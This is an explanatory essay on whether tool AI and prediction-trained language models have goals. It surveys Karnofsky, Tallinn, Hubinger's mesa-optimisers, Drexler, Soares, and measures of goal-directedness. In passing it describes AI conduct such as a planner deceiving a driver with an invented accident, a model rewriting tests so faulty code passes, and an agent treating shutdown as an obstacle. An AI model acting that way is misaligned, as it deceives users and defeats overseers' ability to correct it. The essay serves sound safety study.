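# Tool AI without goals: whether prediction and question answering need a goal function, and how values enter through training

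## What does it mean to call an AI a tool without goals?

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that computes and reports information and leaves every action to people. A route planner, for example, works out the quickest way across a city and draws it on a map, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent, as AI researchers use the word, chooses actions because of their likely outcomes, as a self-driving car does when it steers along the planner's route.

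The distinction comes from the debate about catastrophic risk. Most early arguments that very capable AI could destroy what people care about concern agents. These arguments start with a system that acts to satisfy a goal function (often called a "utility function"), which is a rule that ranks outcomes. If the rule leaves out something that matters to people, a powerful enough agent may sacrifice that thing to score higher. Somebody therefore has to get the right values into the rule before switching the system on, which looks very hard.

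Some people argue that a system that only recognises patterns and answers questions has no goal function, so nobody needs to give it values. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted the best-known version of this idea on the discussion site LessWrong, which credits him with the term "tool AI".

### Karnofsky's case

People kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small organisation that worked on the theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goal function is reasonably in line with what humans want. In May and June 2011, Karnofsky debated the value of that work with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, by phone and then by email, and they made the exchange public (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). A year later, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend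 the institute. One of his main objections was that its staff seemed to assume advanced AI would be an agent.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route changes some settings and gets another. He saw no quantity that the software as a whole is trying to increase, and so no reason for it to deceive anyone.

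Karnofsky described the general contrast as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well. The agent carries out A. Karnofsky argued that neither of the tool's steps, nor the two together, is an instruction to maximise a parameter. He called it "a category error" to describe such a program as "wanting" something.

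This was meant to apply well beyond maps. Karnofsky suspected, though without high confidence, that intelligence always involves considering possible actions and scoring them before doing any of them. A programmer who can separate the scoring from the doing can leave the doing out and write a display instead. He also appealed to the record. Practically all software up to 2012 could run as a tool. IBM's quiz program Watson acted as an agent when it played *Jeopardy!* on television, but it could just as well list its top answers with a score beside each. He therefore thought that the burden of argument lay with those who expected advanced AI to be different. (Whether developers will go on leaving the doing out is a separate matter, and Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, doubts it.)

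He had already answered the objection that good scoring needs good data, and that collecting data is itself a kind of action. He said that D stays fixed, and that if more data would help, the tool can report that and explain how people might collect it. He also didn't think a very powerful tool needed any exotic mechanism. In the emails he compared prediction with arithmetic, where computers overtook people practically overnight by using better hardware to run procedures that people already understood.

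Karnofsky told Tallinn that such a system would still be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted.

### What the pseudocode maximises

On 18 May 2011 Karnofsky wrote the idea out for Tallinn as a few lines of pseudocode. The program works like this:

1. It reads the user's request and builds a scoring rule from it. Karnofsky named this rule `utility_function`.
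2. It goes through a fixed list of possible actions. For each action, `prediction_function` works out the likely outcome from a fixed body of data.
3. It scores each predicted outcome with `utility_function` and keeps the action with the highest score so far.
4. At the end of the list, `report` displays the leading action.

Karnofsky told Tallinn that building the scoring rule requires only understanding what the speaker wants as well as a human would. He described the report as an interface like that of Google Maps. It breaks the action into its components and shows what to expect at different times and under different assumptions. He said only `prediction_function` has to do anything that people and computers couldn't do in 2011.

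It may look odd that a program supposedly without a utility function contains a line with that name. The explanation is in what the program searches over. Write U for the scoring rule that the program builds from the user's question, and f(a, D) for the outcome it predicts from action a and data D. The program computes

a* = the action a, among those the user might take, with the largest U(f(a, D))

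and prints a*. The program's own act is the printing, and at no point does it compare one possible printout with another by their effects. A program that maximised U as a whole would have to make a different calculation:

r* = the report r, among those the program might print, with the largest U(f(printing r, D)).

Suppose a driver asks for the quickest route to the airport. The motorway takes 30 minutes and the ring road 35, but this driver always picks the second route on any list. Karnofsky's program lists the motorway first because it scored best, so the driver takes the ring road and spends 35 minutes getting there. A program that chose its reports by their results would list the motorway second, or make up an accident on the ring road, to get the driver onto the motorway. Both programs contain the same U, but only the second uses it to compare reports, so only the second would choose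 a false report for its effect on the driver.

The argument depends on the prediction treating each action as hypothetical and ignoring the report's own influence. In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012), a reply to Karnofsky's post, one reader pointed out that if the scoring accounts for how the operators will respond to seeing a plan, the consequences of producing the plan begin to count. The two calculations then start to merge. Much of the later dispute, including the 2012 reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, is about whether anyone can keep them separate in a powerful system.

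Tallinn doubted whether systems without goals form a clear class. He mentioned "implicit goals", such as an oracle maximising the probability that its answer is true, and noted that nearly every AI system contains sub-functions that explicitly maximise something. The second point seems to me a weak objection to the pseudocode, because a search for the highest number in a list ends with an entry in that list and doesn't require anything else in the world to change.

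[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The pseudocode answers the complaint about sub-functions fairly well: a search for the highest number in a list ends with an entry in that list, and nothing else in the world has to change."]

The implicit goal is harder to dismiss, because "maximising the probability that the answer is true" can mean two things. A system can look for the answer that the evidence best supports, or it can change the world to make its answer true. Only the second kind of system has a goal in the sense that worried Tallinn.

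Tallinn also proposed testing seemingly safe oracles by asking their designers what the system would do with a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science. He thought it obvious that the system would prefer a future in which the question has an answer, and he wanted to know what would stop it from doing damage while bringing that future about. Karnofsky denied that the system would have such a preference. When he asked which function in the pseudocode worried Tallinn, Tallinn named `prediction_function`. Tallinn later called it a rug that hid all the potential problems, but Karnofsky saw it as only a mathematical formula.

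Tallinn granted that a system of this kind was possible, but he gave less than a 10% chance that it would arrive before other advanced AI, have no side effects, and never help anyone build another type of AI. That estimate is mostly about what people would build and how they would use it. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky recalled guessing that AI experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern, and that the tool-agent distinction was a likely one. He changed his mind as he got to know the field better. This is evidence against his reading of the experts more than against the distinction.

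### Oracles, and two claims

The word "oracle" caused some confusion in these exchanges. Tallinn used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classification, in which oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes, and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. Karnofsky called his system a form of oracle in 2011, but in 2012 he distinguished it from oracles, by which he now meant either a hostile agent in a box or an agent carefully designed to want to answer helpfully. It is simpler to use "oracle" for any system that can only answer questions, whether or not it has goals. An oracle with goals is then an agent whose only actions are its answers, and Karnofsky contends that an oracle need not be an agent.

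His position contains two claims:

- (A) The system has no goal function.
- (B) Nobody therefore needs to specify values for it.

Claim B needs more support than Claim A alone provides, because A is about how the system works, while B is about what its makers can safely leave undone. The problem that B is supposed to remove helps show how much more support it needs.

### The value-loading problem

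*Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, describes the value-loading problem as how to cause an AI to pursue your goals. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), Bostrom describes it as the challenge of giving a superintelligent AI values that would cause it to act beneficially. Both descriptions are about agents, since they concern an AI that pursues goals or acts.

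Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, illustrates the difficulty of writing values directly into code with a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. She needs a function that gives each possible world a utility in proportion to the happiness in it. No programming language has "happiness" among its basic terms, and defining it through enjoyment or human potential only moves the difficulty to those words. Her definition has to end in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Bostrom judged that coding a complete human goal this way was "hopelessly out of reach". Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, quotes this judgment and extends it to much humbler goals, such as maximising paperclips. The programmer would have to specify whether staples count, and whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts even though it could never hold paper. Petersen notes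 that if a paperclip must have a reasonable chance of being useful, the maximiser becomes considerably less threatening, since it has to leave some paper and some people in existence.

Bostrom also considered ways to give an AI values without writing them out, such as reward signals or a process similar to how people acquire values as they grow up. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading-group guide, thought the problem was overblown. He argued that an AI clever enough to manipulate people would need to understand their morality well, so its makers could tell it to do nothing that a chosen list of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of.

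Davis had a point about understanding, since language models now handle words like "happiness" without anyone defining them in terms of memory registers. But a system can understand a value without acting on it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, traces this distinction to David Hume, arguing that a goal function contains information that a model of the world does not. Two minds could agree on every fact and still rank a flourishing civilisation and a universe of paperclips in opposite orders.

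Yudkowsky used this to argue that intelligence alone will not produce good goals. It also gives claim A some support, because if a preference ordering is something added to beliefs, then a system with beliefs and no ordering is at least conceivable. This doesn't show whether anyone can build such a system with current methods.

Claim B is partly right, because a system without goals has no final goal to load. But part of Bostrom's problem remains, because the first line of Karnofsky's pseudocode has to turn a request into a scoring rule, which requires a good understanding of what the user wants. Mistakes are easier to correct, though, because a user who can tell that an answer is bad can ask again.

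### Where a goal function might sit

Karnofsky had in mind programs that people write and can read, whereas language models are produced by training. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. In pretraining, engineers run it on large amounts of text and adjust the numbers so that the words that actually came next get higher probabilities. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Engineers then fine-tune it on examples of requests with good answers. In preference training, people, or models used in their place, rate its answers, and engineers adjust the numbers again to make highly rated answers more likely. Often a separate reward model, trained on such ratings, scores the answers.

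People who argue about such a system's "goal function" may mean any of three things. One is a scoring rule in the program, like `utility_function` in the pseudocode, which a programmer can read to see what it ranks.

"Goal" can also mean the training objective, the quantity that training adjusts the model to improve. In pretraining, this is prediction error, measured as the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The finished model can run without computing this error.

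The third is a learned goal, one that the trained model pursues when it runs, whether or not anybody specified it. The standard comparison is with evolution, which selected for reproduction but, Petersen observes, did so through more immediate rewards such as eating and mating. People eat because they are hungry, and rarely think about descendants when they do.

The goal a system learns can differ from its training objective, though it is easy to confuse the two. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes reinforcement learners, systems that learn from a reward signal, as agents "whose only goal is to maximize expected reward". That may be true of some of them, but it is a claim about the result of training. In a thought experiment by Yudkowsky, engineers show a learning algorithm happy, smiling people as examples of high value. At first the AI makes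 people smile and seems to work well, but once it has the means, it fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces, a goal nobody wrote down. The example concerns a powerful agent and is not evidence that prediction training produces anything similar. Finding that out requires tests on trained models.

Tallinn's worry about `prediction_function` therefore seems more justified now than it did in 2011. If that function is a neural network, nobody wrote its contents, and we can't tell from the surrounding code whether it contains a learned goal. Finding a loss function in the training code also doesn't show that the model pursues a goal.

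### Any behaviour fits some goal

One easy refutation of claim A proves too much, because it applies to every system. Karnofsky himself remarked that one could fit a utility function to the actions of Google Maps, as to any set of actions. To construct such a function for any system, let b(h) be what the system does after a history h of inputs and events. Define U as 1 for every course of events in which the system does b(h) at each step, and 0 for every other. The system maximises U perfectly, and a stone maximises a U constructed in the same way.

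Such a U only restates the behaviour. It can't be used to predict what the system will do in a new situation, because someone has to find that out first and then write it into U. If this counts as having a goal, then everything has one, and the word doesn't distinguish one system from another.

Ascribing a goal to a system is useful when it predicts behaviour in circumstances that weren't used to infer the goal. If a chess program plays to win, for example, we can expect it to take an undefended queen in a position that has never occurred before. The same standard applies to the route planner, which might simply display the quickest route or might act to get drivers to their destinations quickly. For most drivers, both hypotheses predict the same screen. They differ for a driver who always takes the second route on the list, because the second hypothesis predicts that the planner will reorder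 the list or invent an accident to steer that driver onto the quickest route. If the planner does nothing of the kind, even when it has the information and ability to do so, there is no reason to ascribe the extra goal to it.

These judgements come in degrees. A system might pursue something in one setting and not in another, and a handful of tests will not cover every setting. Still, evidence can now count for or against claim A, which would be impossible if any U were allowed.

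### Values without goals

A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy may do harm, for example to someone with an eating disorder, but it has no goal. If its owner subtracts two kilograms from every reading, the scale does not start reading four kilograms heavy to compensate. A shopkeeper who presses a thumb on the scale has the goal of overcharging, and may well look for another way to do it when a customer watches the thumb.

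Like the bathroom scale, software can be skewed without having a goal. A route planner that scores routes on distance and traffic gives no weight to the noise on the streets it sends cars down, or to how frightening a junction is for a new driver. Somebody chose those factors, and the choice favours some people's interests over others'. It affects everyone who follows the map without changing the settings.

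The instruction to summarise the results for the user raises the same issue on a larger scale. Armstrong pointed out that the best plan for some ambitious purpose would probably be a long series of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician, whose overall effect no reader could work out, so the user would depend on the summary. If whoever defines a good summary forgets about human autonomy, the summary could fail to warn the user that a plan violates it. Armstrong concluded that the criteria for the summary take the place of the Friendly goal function. He also expected the tool to seduce its users into accepting plans, but this assumes that it selects summaries for their effect on people, which Karnofsky's pseudocode does not do. Even without that assumption, somebody has to decide which consequences are worth mentioning, and that is a decision about values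 even when the system that carries it out has no goals.

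## Does training a system to predict give it goals?

Whether a language model lacks a goal function (claim A) depends on what training for prediction produces. The training objective is a good place to start because engineers write it down exactly.

### What the prediction loss measures

Suppose a training text consists of the words x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_T. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next word, and the training program computes

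L = −(1/T) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | all the words before it)].

Each term in the training loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a word given a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the total before averaging, a word at 50% adds 0.69, and a word at 1% adds 4.61. Training changes the numbers in the network to lower the average over all the texts.

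A model gets the lowest average loss by matching the frequencies in the texts. If a sentence continues with "yes" in 60% of cases and "no" in 40%, a model that assigns those probabilities has an average loss of 0.67 on that word. A model that assigns 90% to "yes" and 10% to "no" has an average loss of 0.98.

L depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the words in its training texts, not on any state of the world that the model is supposed to bring about. People finished writing those texts before training began, so the model can't lower L by persuading more people to write "yes". A self-driving car that learns from its arrival times is different, because its score depends on what happens on the road after it steers.

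This supports claim A, but it describes only the training objective, and a learned goal can differ from that objective. L constrains only the network's output probabilities, so training might find a network that computes them by running a search of its own. The model might also imitate authors who have goals, or developers might add a later stage of training that rewards outcomes.

### A network that runs its own search

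Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on the system's algorithm, not on its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. Hubinger and colleagues think that networks that classify images generally don't run such a search either.

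A learning algorithm is an optimiser, because it searches through possible settings of a network. If the network it finds also runs a search, there are two optimisers, and their objectives may differ. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a "mesa-optimiser". They imagine a system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Going to doors and going to red things earn the same reward, so you can't tell from the rewards which objective the system has learned. If the doors were blue and other objects were red, a system that had learned to seek red things would navigate skilfully to those objects instead of the doors.

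Why would training produce an internal search at all? Hubinger and colleagues suggest that search saves work when tasks vary a lot, and they illustrate this with a small model. Training can apply P bits of optimisation in total, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate solutions. The environment contains N kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different solution. Building a network that does x bits of searching whenever it runs costs f(x), and training has to divide the remainder among the N tasks. Each task then gets

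(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and training should favour the x that makes this largest. One more bit of internal search helps with every task, while a bit spent on tuning helps with only one, so it pays to go on building the search until the next bit of it costs N bits of training. Take the invented values P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x², which make the best x equal to N/20. With 10 kinds of task, the network does half a bit of searching out of a total of about 100, so nearly all the work happens in training. With 200 kinds, the network does 10 bits, and the whole budget goes into building its search. Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

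Internet text is extremely varied, which on this model favours search. Hubinger and colleagues also expect learned search to be more likely when a system has to model people. People often pursue objectives, and a network that can work out how someone else would plan might reuse the same machinery to make its own plans. Hubinger and colleagues extend this argument to any task with training data produced by people, which includes predicting text.

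Other considerations make a trained network less likely to search through options. Training a network usually takes far more computation than running it once, which favours learned rules of thumb over a fresh search on each run. A limit on running time also discourages search, though being able to store intermediate results helps. Language models that write out long reasoning before they answer can store such results in that text, so the limit on running time is a weaker reason to doubt that they search than it was in 2019.

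But a system can search without having a goal in claim A's sense. Karnofsky's program searches a list of actions and prints the best one. A network could likewise search the possible readings of an ambiguous sentence for the one that fits the context, and nothing outside the network would have to change. The kind of goal that worried Tallinn requires the network to rank outcomes in the world and choose its outputs to bring about those it ranks highest. L does not directly reward this, because the outputs do not affect the text they are scored against. Such a goal could still arise as a by-product of learning to predict planners, but the case for this is theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave arguments rather than examples, and noted that without a precise general definition of "optimiser" it would be hard to tell whether a particular network was one.

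### Imitating authors who have goals

The people who wrote the training text had goals, and a good predictor has to take account of them. If a base model receives the first half of a tenant's email negotiating the rent, the most likely continuation argues for a lower rent. If it receives the landlord's email instead, the most likely continuation argues for a higher one. When a program sends the tenant's version, the landlord receives a message that pushes for a lower rent, much as if a tenant had written it.

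So training on L alone can produce text that pursues goals, and that text can also express opinions. Which goal it pursues depends on the context. The same network argues for either side, and there is no reason to expect it to mention rent when the next document is a soup recipe. Assuming that the model has the goal of lowering the tenant's rent helps us predict its output within one email, but not anywhere else.

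In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI that only imitated human goals and ways of thinking could still be dangerous. It could outperform people because many copies can run in parallel and exchange information very quickly, and an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation, or ordinary moral failings, might then do great harm. For this to happen, though, the AI would have to keep an imitated goal long enough to act on it. A standing prompt or further training can make it do so, but a base model that continues one document and then starts on another has no obvious way to carry the goal across.

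### Rewards for outcomes

Reinforcement learning uses a different objective from L. The model produces its own text or actions, which we can call τ, and a person or program gives the result a reward R(τ). Training then tries to raise

J = the average of R(τ) over everything the model produces.

The prediction loss L is computed on text fixed in advance, while the reinforcement learning objective J is computed on text the model produces. The reward R can also depend on what happens afterwards, such as whether a program runs or a customer buys something. Training on J can therefore strengthen whatever inside the network helps bring about such results.

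Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* treats training as selection among "cognitive patterns", meaning computations inside an AI that influence its actions. For example, one pattern makes a robot grab whatever is in the middle of its view when its detector registers trash there. A pattern gains influence when it makes a significant difference to the AI's actions across many contexts. On this account, if developers reward finished tasks, a habit of trying another method after a failure should gain influence. A habit of rewriting a test until a faulty program passes might also gain influence if the reward doesn't distinguish this from fixing the program.

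Most chat models, unlike base models, have had some training with rewards, even if only preference training, where the reward comes from ratings of answers. L therefore describes all of a base model's training but only the beginning of a chat model's, a difference that people can easily miss when they argue about whether "language models" have goals.

### Drexler's argument from selection

Arguments about AI goals often appeal to evolution. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich discuss one such argument by Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argues that natural selection will act on AI systems and give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources like those of evolved creatures.

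In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that the comparison with evolution supports the opposite conclusion. He starts from the principle that the selection process determines what survives. Evolution selects whole organisms, and an organism that fails to keep itself alive stops passing on its genes, so every other trait depends on self-preservation. AI developers select parameters that reduce error, architectures that learn efficiently, and training procedures and data that produce useful behaviour. None of these criteria includes the survival of an individual system. A discarded version of a network may even contribute to its successor, because training makes small adjustments to the previous version.

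Drexler concludes that current systems have "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence when somebody gives them a task or a role. Organisms have to act without being asked, continue through time and reproduce, but AI systems don't have to do any of these. In the standard argument for AI "drives", Bostrom argued that self-preservation and resources would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. Drexler points out that this applies only to systems that act on final goals, and that being able to reason about goals isn't enough.

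Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* similarly distinguishes the fixed drives of evolved creatures, which are tied to a sense of self, from the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems.

The title of Drexler's essay is stronger than his argument. He accepts that systems learn goal-directed patterns, including self-preservation, from human writing, and he calls this the "mimicry channel". In a note he lists other sources of goal-directed behaviour, including reinforcement learning and design choices that keep a goal in place. He calls the result "contingent agency" and expects that changes in training or design could prevent it. In January 2026 he substantially revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. In the new version he lists claims he is not making. The first is that AI systems cannot exhibit goal-directed behaviour, and he writes that "they can and do".

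His view of reinforcement learning is more debatable. He observes that rewards take the form of parameter updates, and that a system trained to win a game isn't trained to want to play often, or at all. That is true, because an objective defined within each game doesn't reward starting more games. But it does reward persistence within the game, and developers increasingly want systems that persist at tasks much longer than a game.

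Drexler also argues that his opponents bear the heavier burden of proof. They must show that dangerous agency would emerge in all sufficiently capable AI, while he must show only that there is some way to build capable AI that stays under control. This is a fair reply to the claim that safe, capable AI is impossible, but it doesn't help much in determining whether a particular trained model has learned a goal.

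### Soares on long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already given an argument that doesn't depend on selection for survival. In November 2023, people were asking when those who had expected AI "agents" would admit that language models didn't seem to want much. Soares (2023) replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that their lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks were more or less the same fact.

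He uses "want" in what he calls the behaviourist sense. An AI wants an outcome if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, however it works internally. People wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Soares argues that a system that reliably finishes long tasks in the real world must want something in the behaviourist sense, meaning that it keeps turning back towards some target. Such tasks involve unforeseen obstacles, and a system that switched to a different target at each one would rarely finish. He says that the point seems almost tautological.

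Soares also claims, with even less argument by his own account, that the AI's target need not be the one its developers trained for or asked for, just as people who use birth control are not pursuing the reproduction that evolution selected for. He expects a capable AI to pursue a mix of things that correlated with success in training, and to treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

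Drexler's argument doesn't rebut the first of these claims. His own principle implies that developers who select for success at long tasks will get whatever produces it, and Soares says that this includes persistence. They disagree about whether the persistence would stay within the assigned task, as Drexler expects.

Soares and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response on a computer science blog, interprets them as accepting that AI has no wants of its own, and questions whether people should reason about it as if it had agency and preferences.

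### Where to draw the box

Several readers of Soares's post objected that he had shifted between meanings of "want". A chess program plans well and recovers from surprises on the board, but it doesn't try to stop a child from tipping the board over. Either the program doesn't want to win, and planning doesn't require wanting, or it does, and wanting in this sense needn't involve caring about anything outside the game.

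Another reader proposed changing the question put to a system that is good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" If somebody asks about Y instead, the system might still push towards X, or it might use the same skill to answer about Y. If it switches, whoever writes the question controls it, whereas arguments about AI risk depend on the system having a goal that people can't control or easily test. Soares's defenders answered that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a whole plan in advance, so somebody or something has to keep revising it. The reply was that one can ask the system again after each surprise.

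A scaffold, which is ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly and may act on its outputs, makes this concrete:

1. The scaffold sends the model a description of the situation and asks which action would best achieve X.
2. It carries out the action that the model names.
3. It records what happened and goes back to step 1, until X is achieved.

The whole loop keeps returning to X despite obstacles, so it wants X in Soares's sense, but the model inside it may not. If a programmer changes X to Y in step 1, the same model works equally well for Y, and nothing resists the change.

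One participant in the discussion developed this into a property called goal agnosticism. A system is goal agnostic if it meets two conditions:

- No useful description of the system gives it unconditional preferences about states of the external world.
- A random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a powerful optimiser that resists correction.

A calculator meets both, and so does a stone, which shows that the definition is about safety, not usefulness. The word "unconditional" is important. The model that continues the tenant's email argues for a lower rent only when the context is a tenant's email, so it can still be goal agnostic. According to the proposal, most models trained only with the usual prediction loss on varied text fit the definition closely, while agents trained with rare or distant rewards do not. Preference training builds an odd kind of condition into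 the model, which may then fail the strict definition while still seeming much like a tool.

A system that contains a goal-agnostic part also isn't necessarily goal-agnostic as a whole. A calculator is a tool, but a larger machine that contains it may be an agent. A prompt alone can make a goal-agnostic model behave like an agent with a goal. The proposer acknowledged this, and another comment in the same spirit warned that if people keep making the combined system better at removing obstacles, it might become a dangerous optimiser even if no one ever trains a network that has goals of its own.

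Bengio and colleagues offer a convenient way to sort this out by dividing agency into three components: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system and the influence they give it over the world. Goal-directedness is the pursuit of some outcomes over others, and intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. The scaffold adds affordances, because it carries out what the model only describes. It also fixes a goal by repeating X in every request. The intelligence all comes from the model. A developer can reduce risk by cutting back any of the components, for example by limiting what the system may do or keeping its knowledge narrow. (The non-agentic system that Bengio and colleagues propose keeps the intelligence and tries to do without goals.)

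For claim A, then, "Does it have a goal?" must be answered separately for the model and the product around it. The replies to Soares are strongest for a base model, whose objective gives it no direct reason to favour X over Y. They are weaker for a model repeatedly rewarded for finishing long tasks, since it could have learned a habit of persistence that remains when the prompt changes. One reader predicted that AI would write good novels while remaining as much like a tool as the chatbots of 2023. Another replied that the real disagreement was over what "like a tool" meant, and that nobody had said how to measure it.

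### The causal test

Existing measures of goal-directedness each cover only part of what people mean by the term. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if a change in the effects of its actions would lead it to change its policy, the rule that links what it observes to what it does.

They imagine a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can step left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%. If the mouse steps right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it steps left, the probability is 0.30. The experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. A mouse that wants cheese should switch to stepping left. It should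 also switch if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice now makes the mouse slip the wrong way 75% of the time.

A rock blocking a pipe fails the test, because it would sit there just the same if the pipe were wider. A thermostat also fails, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass the test together. Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning. The training process counts as an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy generally doesn't, because its parameters no longer change.

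Language models complicate this last verdict because a model with frozen weights can still respond to a change that a user describes in the prompt. If someone tells the model that the heater now cools the room and asks it to keep the room warm, it may well answer differently. It would then pass the test that the thermostat fails, but only for a goal that the user supplied. To find a goal that belongs to the model, an experimenter would have to keep the assigned task the same, vary what the model's answers cause, and see whether the answers shift in a consistent direction.

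### The maximum-entropy measure

The causal test gives a yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how far a system's behaviour supports the hypothesis that it pursues a certain goal. They take up an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Their measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the improvement in prediction over pure chance:

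MEG_U(π) = max_q E_π [ Σ_D ( log q(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, U is the proposed utility function, D runs over the system's decisions, and n_D is the number of options at each decision. E_π is the average over what the system actually does. The policies q are the hypothesis's predictions. For each level of success at U, q is the most random policy that achieves exactly that level, so using it adds no assumptions about the system beyond how well it does. Because every level is included, a clumsy system can still count as pursuing a goal.

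Take a system that repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which carries a reward, and picks the rewarded one 90% of the time. Let U be +1 for the reward and −1 for the other option. The calculation has four steps:

1. The candidate policies q give the rewarded option a probability of e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β stands for how reliably the system pursues U. β = 0 gives 50%, and larger values give more.
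2. The best prediction uses the β that gives 90%, which is log 3, or about 1.10.
3. The average log probability of this prediction is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 = −0.33. For a coin toss it is log 0.5 = −0.69.
4. The difference is 0.37 nats, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

A system that always picked the reward would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores only 0.19. The score rises steeply near perfection because a goal hypothesis predicts rare failures badly. A system that avoided the reward 90% of the time would score 0.37, the same as one that picked it 90% of the time, because both patterns are equally unlikely to be accidental.

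MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any utility function U that its decisions can't affect. They also tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. Scores fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. For agents that played perfectly, the score for the official goal fell as the target area grew from one square to four, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

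The score depends on which variables U may refer to. If U may refer to a system's own outputs, any deterministic system gets the highest score, because "produce exactly these outputs" then counts as a goal. By the same reasoning, a stone would be a perfect maximiser. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining U over effects in the world instead, and they note that scoring a language model on the text it produces would therefore tell us little. A low score doesn't prove that a system has no goal, because it may be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure. A goal that predicts behaviour well in one setting may also fail to predict it in another.

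### Tests on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, point out a problem with measures that rest on performance. A model that builds a bad tower may not be trying, or may not be able to build a better one. Tom Everitt, who had worked on both of the earlier measures, and his colleagues therefore define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. In symbols,

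GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's abilities − random result).

In an invented example, random choices give towers 15 cm high on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model manages 17 cm. Its GD is then 2/3. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by using them fully.

The experiments used a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure a block any number of times, but the readings were noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In one task it had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In another it was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible. In a third it had to build those two towers while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted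 it. The last task combined all of these.

To find out what each model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested individual skills, such as estimating the height of one block. They then ran 10,000 simulations for each setting to estimate how well a model with those skills would do on the whole task. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times on each task for each number of blocks.

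Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest but still seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each of five blocks once and got three readings above 10 cm, all of which must have been too high. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but it built the tower without doing so, and the result was poor.

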